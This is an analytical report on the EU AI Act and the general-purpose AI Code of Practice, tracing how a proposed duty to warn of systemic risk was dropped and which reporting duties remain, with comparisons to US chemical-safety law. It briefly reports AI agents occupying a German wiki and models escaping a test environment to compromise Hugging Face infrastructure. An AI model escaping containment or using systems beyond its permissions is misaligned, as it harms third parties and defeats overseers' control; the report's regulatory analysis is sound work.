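# What counts as strong reason to believe that an AI model's systemic risk may materialise, and when its provider must report it

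## The proposed duty to warn and what replaced it

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a tool that sorts job applications. One chapter concerns general-purpose AI models, the adaptable models that underlie products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and that other firms build into their own products. The most capable of these are classed as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and their providers have extra duties. A provider is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market.

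A model is classed as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the European Commission designates it. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises the providers of these models. Article 55(1) requires providers to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, secure it against cyberattack, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". It does not require them to tell the AI Office about a danger that has not yet caused harm.

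This follows from the definitions. Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the provider through the firms that build on the model to the people who use it. Because foreseeable effects are enough, a systemic risk can exist before anyone has been harmed.

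A serious incident is a different kind of thing. Article 3(49) covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

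"Leads to" means that the harm has happened. The definition of "serious incident" also refers to systems, and the Act has no separate definition for models, although Article 55(1)(c) applies the term to providers of models. So under the Act's wording, a provider may know a great deal about a foreseeable effect and have nothing to report until actual harm occurs.

### The strong-reason clause

The Act left much of the detail to a code of practice, and the AI Office appointed independent experts to chair the drafting. In November 2024, the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) listed four notifications that signatories, the providers that sign the Code, would have to send to the AI Office. Three are triggered by events with a recorded date: an estimate of the computing power for a training run, a new version of the provider's safety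 framework, and a coming decision to release a model. The fourth, in Sub-Measure 20.4, depends on what the provider believes, because signatories would have to send a warning "if they have strong reason to believe substantial systemic risk might materialise".

That is nearly the whole clause. The chairs attached no deadline, form or examples, and they knew it was unfinished, because they printed an open question beneath it: "What constitutes strong reason to believe systemic risk might materialise?" The question omits the clause's word "substantial". One of the chairs' drafting principles was that providers should understand as clearly as possible how to satisfy each measure, and the clause fell far short of that. Four of its words are uncertain, in different ways.

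The phrase "strong reason" leaves unclear whether a provider has a reason only when its leadership believes something, or also when the evidence is in an evaluation log that nobody senior has opened. Under the first reading, a company benefits from not looking. It is also unclear how strong the reason must be, because EU legislators use many such phrases without ranking them. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the AI Act, has authorities act in neighbouring provisions on "reason", "reasonable grounds" and "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect an infringement, and it defines none of these phrases.

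Systemic risk already requires a significant impact, so "substantial" either repeats the definition, in which case every systemic risk qualifies, or sets a higher threshold that the chairs did not define. They could have tied the clause to one of the severity tiers in Sub-Measure 9.3 of the first draft. They also did not specify which quantity has to be substantial. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of catastrophe and an even chance of moderate damage are both combinations of probability and severity, and it is hard to say which of them the word was meant to cover.

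The word "might" is probably the clause's most serious flaw. Anything with a probability above zero might happen, and a model in this class carries systemic risk by legal definition, so no provider could sensibly deny that the risk might materialise. Combined with "strong reason to believe", the word makes the clause require strong evidence of a weak claim. Suppose a provider estimates a 1 in 100 chance that its model will help someone carry out a major attack in the coming year, and has good grounds for thinking that the true figure is not much lower. It has strong reason to believe that such an attack might happen, but no reason to believe that one will, since its own estimate makes an attack very unlikely. The clause, read literally, requires the provider to notify. But a busy compliance officer could easily read "might" as "is likely to" and conclude that no notification is required.

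The word "materialise" is also ambiguous. A risk is a combination of probability and severity, and only the harm itself can happen, which suggests that a risk materialises when the harm occurs. But people who work on AI safety also talk of a risk becoming real when a model acquires a dangerous ability, and most of a provider's evidence is about abilities.

A hypothetical case shows how the readings differ. A provider tests a new model and finds a dangerous capability: it can break into the kind of network that hospitals run, with no human help. A month after release, harm becomes likely when the provider's monitoring finds an account that has used the model to map one hospital group's network and write working attack code. Four days later the harm is under way, as the hospitals lose their patient records and start turning ambulances away. A provider that notified the AI Office at any of these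 three points could claim to have followed Sub-Measure 20.4, because the wording does not make clear which of them counts. Article 3(49) becomes relevant only at the third point, and even then it would be open to dispute whether the disruption was "irreversible" or whether harm to patients met the definition by another route.

A lawyer could have narrowed some of this with the usual methods of interpretation, which consider the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the provision. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) applies these methods to a different part of the final Code. The ordinary meaning of "might" lowers the threshold. The surrounding text is more helpful. In the first draft, Measure 18 covered serious incidents and near misses, in which a serious incident almost happened.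 Sub-Measure 20.3 had signatories submit their risk reports before a release. To add anything to these provisions, Sub-Measure 20.4 had to cover what a provider learns after submitting the report but before a serious incident or near miss. The same draft's taxonomy also lists dangerous capabilities among the *sources* of systemic risk, alongside a model's propensities and the conditions of its use, which suggests that a capability alone does not amount to a systemic risk.

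On its own terms, the clause is best read as aimed at the middle stage of the hospital case (the account with the attack code). A test result could also have triggered it if the result was new, convincing and missing from the last report. This reading is a reconstruction, because the chairs never answered their own question.

### How the clause disappeared

The European Commission published the next version on 19 December 2024. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) the same chairs kept the idea in the headline and dropped it from the body. Commitment 19 still has signatories notifying the AI Office of "substantial systemic risks where appropriate". Four measures follow to carry the commitment out:

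- Measure 19.1 requires notice within two weeks when the computing power planned for a training run exceeds the Act's threshold.
- Measure 19.2 gives signatories five business days to pass on an updated safety framework.
- Measure 19.3 sets the same five days for the provider's assessment of whether that framework is adequate.
- Measure 19.4 requires the Model Report, in which a signatory explains to the AI Office why a model's systemic risks are acceptable, by the time the model goes on the market.

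No measure deals with substantial systemic risks. A signatory would have had a commitment with no instructions for keeping it.

The second draft keeps the words "strong reason to believe" in Measure 19.1, but uses them in an exemption from notification instead of a duty to warn. Signatories could choose not to notify the AI Office of a model if they had strong reason to believe that they would not put it on the EU market. The draft still does not define the phrase.

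In the same weeks, the chairs made the duties on incidents more precise. Commitment 17 of the second draft has signatories investigate any suspicion that their model was involved in a serious incident, and report once they have confirmed it. This is a standard of evidence, meaning how strong the evidence must be before a duty applies, and a company could write its two steps into a procedure. The chairs also weakened the provision on near misses. The first draft had signatories set up processes to report them, but in the second the chairs only encouraged such reports. Together, these changes moved the reporting duties towards events that have already happened.

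In March 2025, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), again by Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, dropped the headline too. Its Commitment II.14 no longer mentions "substantial systemic risks". It covers information about models that meet the condition for the systemic-risk class, and regular notice of how the signatory is implementing the Code. The British trade association techUK (2025) summarised the third draft's notifications as a way to keep the AI Office "in the loop about emergent risks", which describes the first draft's proposal better than it describes Commitment II.14. One route for warnings did remain. Under Commitment II.13, signatories promised not to retaliate against a worker who gives the AI Office information about systemic risks, but they made no general commitment to report a worrying test result themselves.

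The chairs gave no reason in the drafts for removing the clause. The second draft has many boxes explaining changes, including two in Commitment 19, one on estimates of computing power and one on the timing of Model Reports. Neither mentions the removed clause. The 354 responses to the survey on the first draft may contain an explanation, but the chairs did not cite one.

Sub-Measure 20.4 may have been dropped because it was vague or because it overlapped with the incident and risk reports. The most likely reason seems to be that it had a weak legal basis in the AI Act, which requires reports of serious incidents but not of risks. Providers were raising similar objections to neighbouring provisions at the time. According to the chairs' notes, they complained that publishing Model Reports "goes beyond the requirements of the AI Act", and they worried that sending a report to the AI Office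 before release would look like asking for permission. The chairs made concessions on both points. The same pressure may have led them to drop Sub-Measure 20.4, but this is only an inference from how they treated those provisions.

The final text, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, contains no separate duty to warn. Incident reports, Model Reports and updates to those reports each cover part of what the proposed duty covered, and each has its own triggers.

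### Whom the Code binds

From here on, "the Code" means that Safety and Security Chapter, which was published on 10 July 2025 alongside chapters on transparency and copyright. It is voluntary. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) calls the wider Code the "default and straightforward means for demonstrating compliance", which is accurate but incomplete. Article 55(2) of the Act lets providers rely on a code of practice to show that they meet Article 55(1) until a harmonised European standard exists, and the Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, judged this one adequate in August 2025. But the final Code, like the preamble to the third draft, says that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a signatory that follows the Code fully can still be accused of breaking the Act.

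*General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, a short web chronology, lists Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic as committing to sign by the end of July 2025, and Meta as refusing. The news site Arab48 reports in *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) that all five were on the Commission's published list of signatories in October 2026. A provider can also sign a single chapter, as xAI had done with the Safety and Security Chapter when the Commission first published its list in August 2025. Because the list can change, anyone judging a particular provider should check whether it is on the list and which chapters it has signed.

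A provider that has not signed the Code does not have to follow its procedures, but it still has all of its duties under the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that such a provider may show compliance by other appropriate methods. Under Article 55(2), it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means". The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest a gap analysis, in which the provider compares its own measures with those in the Code. In practice, the Code is therefore likely to serve as the benchmark even for companies that rejected it. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have a transitional period until 2 August 2027 under Article 111.

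Every provider in the class, signatory or not, must report serious incidents, and companies do use this duty. In September 2026 a Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report after thousands of agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had used a German developers' wiki as a noticeboard, as ABC Color reported in *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). OpenAI also told the AI Office about the events of July 2026, when its models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Herbosch and Bastians (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. Both reports concerned events that had already happened, so neither needed a strong-reason clause. They are not evidence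 of what a provider would disclose about a danger that has not yet materialised.

### Changes up to December 2026

The legislators could have revisited these rules in the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, but did not. Their changes to Article 3 concern the term "safety component" and the size of companies, so the definitions of risk, systemic risk and serious incident are unchanged. Articles 51 to 55 are also unchanged. Under a new Article 75(1a), serious-incident reports about certain high-risk AI systems go to the AI Office, including reports about some systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. This matters to a company that sells both, but the duty again concerns incidents.

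One amendment does affect the Code's standing. The old Article 56(6) allowed the Commission to approve a code of practice by implementing act and give it general validity across the Union, which could have extended the Code's commitments to companies that had not signed it. Under the new Article 56(6), the Commission assesses and monitors codes and publishes its view of their adequacy, and the sentence on general validity is gone. The Commission can still write common rules under Article 56(9) if it finds a code inadequate. A duty to warn could return through such rules, a revised Code or a harmonised standard. No amendment or guidance published by early December 2026 is known to have brought it back. The Commission's October report on the Code covers who within a company is responsible for systemic risk, and does not take the November 2024 question any further than the chairs did.

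## Which reporting duty a warning sign triggers

Because the Code has no separate duty to warn, a provider that finds something worrying has to work out which of five narrower duties apply. Two come from the AI Act and bind every provider in the class, while the other three come from the Code and bind only its signatories. More than one duty can apply to the same finding, so a provider should go through all five questions below even after answering "yes" to one.

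### Does the model meet the classification test?

Article 52(1) requires a provider to notify the Commission when a model has the high-impact capabilities that put it in the systemic-risk class. The provider must do so within two weeks of the model meeting this condition or, in the wording on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, after "it becomes known that it will be met". A provider can usually tell whether a model will meet the condition from the computing power it plans to use, before there is a model to test. But a model below the Act's computing threshold also meets the condition if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, so a surprising test result can trigger this duty for a model that its provider had never placed in the class.

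The notification under Article 52(1) concerns the model's classification, and the provider need not discuss whether harm is near. Once the provider has notified a model, new evidence of danger creates no further duty under Article 52(1). The provider may attach arguments to the notification that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. Article 52 does not expressly require the provider to correct those arguments if later tests contradict them, although the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative.

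### Has harm occurred that the model may have caused?

Article 55(1)(c), as reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, requires providers to "keep track of, document, and report" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. In Measure 9.3 of the Code, Samwald and colleagues list the harms that count. A listed harm counts if signatories "establish or suspect with reasonable likelihood" a causal relationship between it and the model, even without proof.

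Each category in Measure 9.3 refers to harm that has already happened ("the disruption", "the breach", "the death"). The provider's suspicion concerns only whether its model contributed to that harm. A provider that suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model will cause a death next month does not have to report this under Measure 9.3. The measure treats a serious cybersecurity breach as a harm in itself, including theft of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), so a break-in can be reportable before the thieves use what they took.

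The European Commission has also drafted guidance on serious incidents for high-risk AI systems, published in Italy as *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025). It mentions the duty in Article 55(1)(c) but appears to leave it out of scope, so model providers should be careful about relying on its explanations.

### Does the case for acceptable risk still hold?

Most warnings without harm belong here. Measure 7.2 requires a Model Report to contain a detailed justification for why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, together with the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Under Measure 7.6, signatories must update the report if they have "reasonable grounds to believe" that the justification "has been materially undermined". The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

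1. One of the conditions that the signatory listed in its own report has come about.
2. The model's capabilities, propensities (tendencies to behave in certain ways) or affordances (such as access to tools) have changed materially or will do so.
3. The ways in which people use the model or build it into other systems have changed materially or will do so.
4. A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar model.
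5. New developments suggest that the risk assessment was materially inaccurate, for example because better testing methods have appeared or because the old tests turn out to be a poor guide to behaviour outside the laboratory.

Under the fourth ground, an accident involving a competitor's model can oblige a signatory to update its own report. This is because the Code's glossary defines a "similar model" by its capabilities, propensities and affordances, as far as the signatory knows them from public or private information, regardless of who developed it.

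The strong-reason clause left unclear whether a company could avoid the duty by not drawing the obvious conclusion. The words "have reasonable grounds" also help with this problem. Under Measure 7.6, the time for an update runs from when the company "becomes aware of the grounds", so the company must know the facts but need not have accepted what they imply. It is still hard to say whether a company is aware of facts in a test log that nobody has read.

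An update can take time, because Measure 1.2 requires the signatory to repeat the full risk assessment, except for any parts that are still appropriate, and to add the results to the report with a log of the changes. The AI Office gets access once the update is "confirmed", which the glossary defines as having received the approvals required by the signatory's own governance procedures. So when there are reasonable grounds, the signatory first does this work internally, then notifies the AI Office once it has approved the update.

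### Does the safety framework still work?

A Model Report covers one model, or sometimes several, while the safety framework describes how the provider assesses and limits systemic risk in general. Measure 1.3 requires a signatory to assess its framework if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or its own adherence to the framework, "has been or will be materially undermined". The examples include a planned change in how the signatory develops models, incidents that are "likely to indicate" unacceptable risk, and safeguards that are likely to become materially less effective. Because it includes the words "will be", Measure 1.3 extends further into the future than the main clause of Measure 7.6.

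However, Measure 1.4 gives the AI Office access to the framework and its updates but does not mention assessments. The second draft would have required signatories to send their assessments. If a company finds that its staff ignored the framework for three months but that the text needs no change, Measure 1.4 does not require it to send that finding to anyone.

The framework also contains forecasts, which are the closest thing in the Code to advance notice of danger. For each systemic risk with risk tiers (measurable levels of capability or risk that call for stated safeguards), Measure 1.1 requires the signatory to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, and to keep that estimate up to date. A company whose forecast moves from "in two years" to "this spring" therefore has a revised estimate to give the AI Office before the model exists.

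### Will the risk soon cease to be acceptable?

Measure 4.2 applies when a signatory cannot determine that the risks are acceptable, or when it is "reasonably foreseeable" that it will soon be unable to. Before going any further with the model, the signatory must add safeguards and assess the risks again. It must also restrict or withdraw the model if necessary.

Measure 4.2 covers risks further in the future than the main clause of Measure 7.6 does and requires more of the provider, but it does not itself require the provider to notify the AI Office. The AI Office learns of the problem only if the new assessment leads to an updated Model Report or framework. Suppose a provider sees that giving its model a new tool next month would make the risk unacceptable, and cancels the plan. The provider has complied with Measure 4.2 and its Model Report is still accurate, so the AI Office may never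 hear of a danger that could also exist in other companies' models.

| Route | Trigger | Standard of evidence | Actual harm needed? | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification notice, Article 52(1) (all providers) | The model has high-impact capabilities, or will have them | The condition is met, or "it becomes known that it will be met" | No | Commission |
| Serious-incident report, Article 55(1)(c) and Measure 9.3 (the Act's duty binds all providers; the Code's detail binds signatories) | A listed harm to which the model contributed | "Establish or suspect with reasonable likelihood" that the model was a cause | Yes | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
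| Model Report update, Measure 7.6 (signatories) | The case for acceptable risk no longer holds | "Reasonable grounds to believe" | No | AI Office, after internal approval |
| Framework assessment, Measure 1.3 (signatories) | The framework, or adherence to it, is failing or will fail | "Reasonable grounds to believe" | No | AI Office, but only for an updated framework |
| Action on unacceptable risk, Measure 4.2 (signatories) | The risk is not acceptable, or soon will not be | "Reasonably foreseeable" for future risk | No | Nobody under this measure |

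### How the standards of evidence compare

Neither the Act's definitions nor the Code's glossary covers any of these phrases, so we have to rank them by their ordinary meaning. Most combine a state of mind, such as suspecting or believing, with a description of how good the grounds for it are. Several can be ranked if the proposition being suspected or believed is the same.

"Reason to suspect" is the lowest of the three standards. Article 90 applies it to the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts, which the European Commission says advises the AI Office and alerts it to systemic risks. According to the Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel may send a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the classification conditions. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is a higher standard, since people often suspect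 things they do not yet believe. "Strong reason to believe" is higher still, but the phrase appears in none of the final Code's ten commitments.

The strength of "suspect with reasonable likelihood" is harder to judge. The drafters must have meant that the causal link is reasonably likely, although read literally the phrase applies the likelihood to the suspecting. This standard requires more than a bare suspicion and probably less than a belief. One could fairly argue that "reasonable grounds" never require more than a reasonable likelihood, and the Code doesn't settle the point.

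The Commission's own standard, "serious and substantiated concern", is a condition for intervening in a company's business and does not fit on this scale. Under Article 93(1)(b), which the European Commission's *Article 93* page gives as amended to July 2026, the Commission may request mitigation measures if its evaluation of a model under Article 92 has given rise to such a concern about a systemic risk at Union level. "Substantiated" describes the evidence, "serious" seems to describe what is at stake, and the concern must come from that evaluation. A provider that waited for evidence of that quality before updating its own report would be applying the wrong test.

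Even the phrases that can be ranked apply to different claims, and that difference often matters more than the ranking. The panel needs only a suspicion, but it must suspect something "concrete", or "concrete and identifiable" in the words of the European Commission's *Recital 163* page. General unease about a powerful model would not qualify. The strong-reason clause did not require anything concrete, only strong reason to believe that a risk "might" materialise. The final Code still uses "might materialise" in its glossary, to help define the risk scenarios that signatories must write for every systemic risk they identify.

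The final Code also partly settles what "materialise" means. An appendix describes risks that "can materialise rapidly" and that cause persistent changes "once materialised", so in the Code a risk materialises when the harm happens.

Measure 7.6 avoids the problem with "might" because its test is whether the provider's own argument still holds. Suppose a Model Report relies on an estimate that the yearly chance of a major attack carried out with the model's help is 1 in 1,000, and new evidence raises the estimate to 1 in 100. An attack is still very unlikely, but the provider has excellent grounds to believe that its justification no longer holds, so it must update the report. A second provider that had estimated 1 in 100 from the start, and had explained why it accepted that figure, would have nothing to update after seeing the same evidence.

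This design seems sensible because the AI Office hears what is new instead of receiving the same general warning every month. Its weakness is that a vague justification is hard to undermine. A provider that wrote only that "residual risk is low" could receive a lot of bad news without ever reaching the trigger. Measure 7.2 is meant to prevent this by requiring detail and a list of conditions under which the justification would fail, but that works only if the AI Office returns vague reports to providers.

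### An example: a model passes a risk tier

Suppose a signatory releases a model in March, and its Model Report places the model below the tier at which it could break into a hospital-sized computer network without human help. In June the signatory's testers try a better method, and the model breaks into such a network. There is no sign that anyone else has used it this way.

Article 52(1) requires no further notification, because the provider notified the model before release and the new result does not change its class. Article 55(1)(c) and Measure 9.3 require no report, because no harm has occurred that the model could have caused. The result should not count as a near miss just because an attack could have happened at any time since March. By that standard, every dangerous capability in a released model would be a near miss, and the term would no longer be useful. Even if the result did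 count, the outcome would be the same, since the Code treats near misses as grounds for updating the Model Report.

Measure 7.6 does apply, because the justification relied on the claim that the model was below the tier, and that claim was false. The fifth ground fits best, because a better test showed that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate. The second ground would fit instead if further training or a new tool had raised the model's capability since March. The first ground would also apply if the provider had listed "the model reaches this tier" among its conditions for failure.

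Passing a tier does not by itself make a risk unacceptable, because the framework states which safeguards each tier calls for. The provider's justification may still hold after the June result if it had put the higher tier's safeguards in place before release and had argued in the report that the risk was acceptable even if the model turned out to be that capable. A provider that relies on this should be able to point to the passage in its report where it made the argument.

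Under Measure 1.3, what the company must do when a model passes a tier depends on which tier it was. Companies define tiers because they expect their models to reach them, so passing one does not show that the framework has failed. But Measure 4.1 requires at least one tier that the model has not reached. If the model has passed the highest tier, the company must define a new one and send the AI Office the changed framework. The company's forecast of when its models would reach the tier it passed is also out of date.

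Measure 4.2 may require the quickest response. If the safeguards for the higher tier are not in place, the company has to add them, and it may have to restrict access in the meantime, even if the updated report is unfinished. The result can also affect the company's other models, because the Code lets a signatory do less testing on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A model cannot serve as the reference if there are reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are not acceptable.

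So the June result requires the company to update its Model Report, and possibly its framework, but not to file an incident report. If the company later finds in its logs that someone used the model to break into a hospital network, it will have to file an incident report in addition to the updated Model Report.

### Grave warnings without harm

The tier example works out tolerably well because the finding concerned the model and the company had time to repeat its assessment. In the hospital case, the finding concerns an account with attack code rather than the model, and the company does not have that time. At that stage there is neither a serious incident nor a near miss. The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise", and the attack may still happen.

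Whether Measure 7.6 applies then depends on what the provider had predicted. If it claimed in its Model Report that safeguards would stop users from getting working attack code, the justification has failed and the provider must update the report. But if it said that a few users would get that far and that monitoring would catch them, events have gone as predicted. The provider would then have no duty to tell the AI Office anything, just when a warning would help the hospitals most. This is the largest gap left by removing the strong-reason clause.

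The wiki episode of 2026 exposed a similar gap. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes how OpenAI's agents occupied the dormant site for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there, with nothing stolen and no measurable harm shown. OpenAI called this misalignment, meaning that the agents were not doing what their developer intended. TNW points out that such behaviour, with no concrete consequence, "has no obvious reporting clock". Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has explained which duty the report fell under, so the filing does not show that the Commission considers such reports compulsory.

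It is also unclear whether these duties cover models that are never released. OpenAI said that an internal research model that it never released was chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, and TNW reads the duties in Article 55 as starting only when a model goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model supports that reading because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. But Article 55(1)(b) expressly covers risks from "the development" of these models, and the Code applies to a model's whole life, including before release. One way to reconcile the texts is to read the duties as covering the development of a model only if its provider later places it on the market. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU's investigation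 of OpenAI and Anthropic had raised this question.

Companies sometimes talk to the Commission without waiting for a clear duty. In July 2026, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about hacking incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office also holds regular "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* page calls a "first tool of choice". A provider with the hospital warning could voluntarily use this channel the same day, but it would do so without the Code's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which covers only serious-incident reports.

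The AI Office may also hear from people outside the company's management. According to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, the scientific panel can send its alert by a simple majority of its members, which is 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give independent evaluators access to their models, and normally lets a company delay publication of the evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days. Under Measure 8.3, one sign of a healthy risk culture is that a company does not retaliate against workers who give authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe is true. An employee could therefore pass on the hospital warning even if the company had no duty to report it. But none of these people is likely to see the account with the attack code as early as the provider does, and the panel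 and the evaluators may never see it.

In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs asked the AI Office to keep issuing guidance on how to comply with the Code "in light of new developments", and to allow emergency updates in very rare cases. Brief guidance on imminent danger could close much of the gap for signatories.

### Whether Article 55 already requires a warning

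A more far-reaching argument is that the Act already contains a duty to warn. Article 55(1)(a) requires providers to evaluate their models and to document adversarial testing "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks". Article 55(1)(b) requires them to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". If these words include a duty to warn, it applies to the hospital case and to providers that have not signed the Code and so have no commitment to update a Model Report.

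The case for this reading depends on the word "mitigate". A provider can usually reduce a danger by changing or withdrawing its model. But once it has published the model's weights for anyone to download, it cannot take them back, and telling the authorities may be the only useful thing left to do. EU courts interpret provisions so that they have practical effect, a principle known as *effet utile*, which the European Commission also considered in its October report. If a provider could stay silent about a danger when it cannot withdraw the model, the duty to mitigate would have little effect in that case.

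The Code also offers some support. It cites Article 55(1) as part of the legal basis for Model Reports, which concern risks that have not yet caused harm. If Article 55(1) can support a report explaining why the risks are acceptable, there is no obvious reason it could not also support a message that they no longer are. However, the reporting may rest instead on the other provision cited there, Article 56(5), which deals with how participants in a code report to the AI Office. That provision would not provide a basis for requiring reports from a provider that never signed the Code.

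The main argument against a duty to report warning signs under Article 55(1) is its wording. The legislators wrote "report" in point (c), which covers serious incidents, but not in points (a) or (b). They could have required notice of something that has not happened yet, as they did in Article 52(1). They also gave the task of raising an alarm about suspected risks to the scientific panel, and even the panel only "may" do it. Another argument is legal certainty. The Commission can fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, and a fine would be hard to justify if a careful reader could not find the duty in the text.

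These objections seem decisive against a general duty to warn, but not against a narrower claim. If a provider knows of a grave and specific danger that it cannot contain but the authorities could, and it says nothing, it has arguably breached its duty to mitigate. That duty is in the text, and a warning would be the only way to comply with it in such a case. No published decision is known to have tested this argument. Enforcement would also be awkward, because Article 93(1)(a) lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 but does not mention Article 55. The Commission would have to use its other powers.

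## How much evidence other safety laws require before a report

Neither "strong reason" nor "reasonable grounds to believe" has an official definition. AI laws are few and recent, but laws in other fields have used similar phrases for decades, and regulators and courts have applied them to real evidence. Their decisions do not bind the AI Office, and the American ones have no legal force in the EU. But they can help clarify whether someone must already have been hurt, whose knowledge counts as the company's, and how long a company may investigate before it reports. A company needs to know all three to apply a standard of evidence.

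### Chemicals

Section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act is the closest parallel to the strong-reason clause. A company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical must "immediately inform" the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) when it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical "presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment". The statute exempts only a company that knows the agency has already been adequately informed. Congress added the duty after hearing allegations that industry groups had withheld evidence of cancer among workers, according to the EPA Environmental Appeals Board's *In re Elementis Chromium, Inc* (2015).

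Like Sub-Measure 20.4, section 8(e) combines a standard of evidence with a "substantial" risk. But section 8(e) requires the chemical to *present* the risk, whereas the Code's chairs wrote of a risk that "might materialise". A chemical can present a risk before it has harmed anyone, so the word "present" avoids the problem with "might" without making the duty depend on harm.

In its guidance on section 8(e), EPA (2003) tells companies not to wait for conclusive evidence before reporting. The evidence should "reliably ascribe the effect to the chemical", but EPA expects that it will usually leave uncertainty about how substantial the risk is.

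EPA also explains "substantial", which the chairs did not. It considers how serious the effect is and how probable, and it weighs the two differently for different effects. For cancer, birth defects, death and similar harms to people, the chemical's presence on the market is enough evidence of exposure. For contamination of soil or water, the company must also have evidence that significant exposure has occurred or is likely. EPA does not consider the chemical's economic and social benefits.

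Preliminary results from an unfinished study can be reportable. A company may consider whether other evidence supports a test-tube result before deciding whether to report it. A single case of cancer or death in a human is enough if one or a few chemicals are "strongly implicated"; otherwise, EPA expects a pattern. EPA also accepts that weak signals can be enough when combined, and gives the example of dizziness in a group of exposed workers together with early laboratory results that show neurological damage.

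EPA considers a company to have obtained information as soon as any officer or employee "capable of appreciating the significance" of it has obtained it. EPA also counts information that a prudent person in the same position would be expected to know. Employees have a personal duty to report too, unless the company has an internal procedure for such reports. Under that procedure, the company must tell an employee in writing whether it passed the report on to EPA and, if it did not, that the employee may go to EPA directly. Reports are due within 30 calendar days of obtaining the information, including any time spent checking it.

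The case of DuPont and PFOA, a chemical used in making Teflon products, shows what EPA regards as enough evidence to require a report. In 1981 DuPont tested pregnant workers and their children and obtained the first direct evidence that PFOA crosses the human placenta. The Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data* reports that the company moved female employees away from the chemical and advised them to consult doctors before becoming pregnant, but did not tell EPA. The agency learned of the data in 2001 from a lawyer who was suing the company.

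DuPont was ready to argue that the data only confirmed animal findings it had already reported and did not prove a substantial risk. In a memorandum explaining the settlement, EPA replied that it had no earlier human data on the point and that it gives human exposure data more weight than animal data. EPA put the theoretical maximum penalty for this one failure at about $184 million. DuPont settled without conceding any facts, so the case is evidence only of how EPA reads section 8(e), not of how a court would.

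Two other counts against DuPont are relevant to AI. The company had set its own guideline of 1 part per billion for PFOA in drinking water, and EPA treated readings above that level in people's homes as reportable. EPA also treated blood samples from twelve neighbours of the plant as reportable. These contained between 15.7 and 128 parts per billion. Twelve samples would normally be weak evidence, but EPA could compare them with an average of about 5 parts per billion in the general population. But EPA conceded that it might have recovered nothing for the drinking-water readings, partly because its own announcements in the 1990s had made it unclear what companies had to report.

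In 2002 Elementis Chromium received a study, commissioned by its trade group, that linked a form of chromium to lung cancer in factory workers. One company official decided on his own, without looking at the Act or EPA's guidance, that the findings were not unexpected enough to report. A judge later fined the company about $2.6 million, but the EPA Environmental Appeals Board reversed the penalty in 2015.

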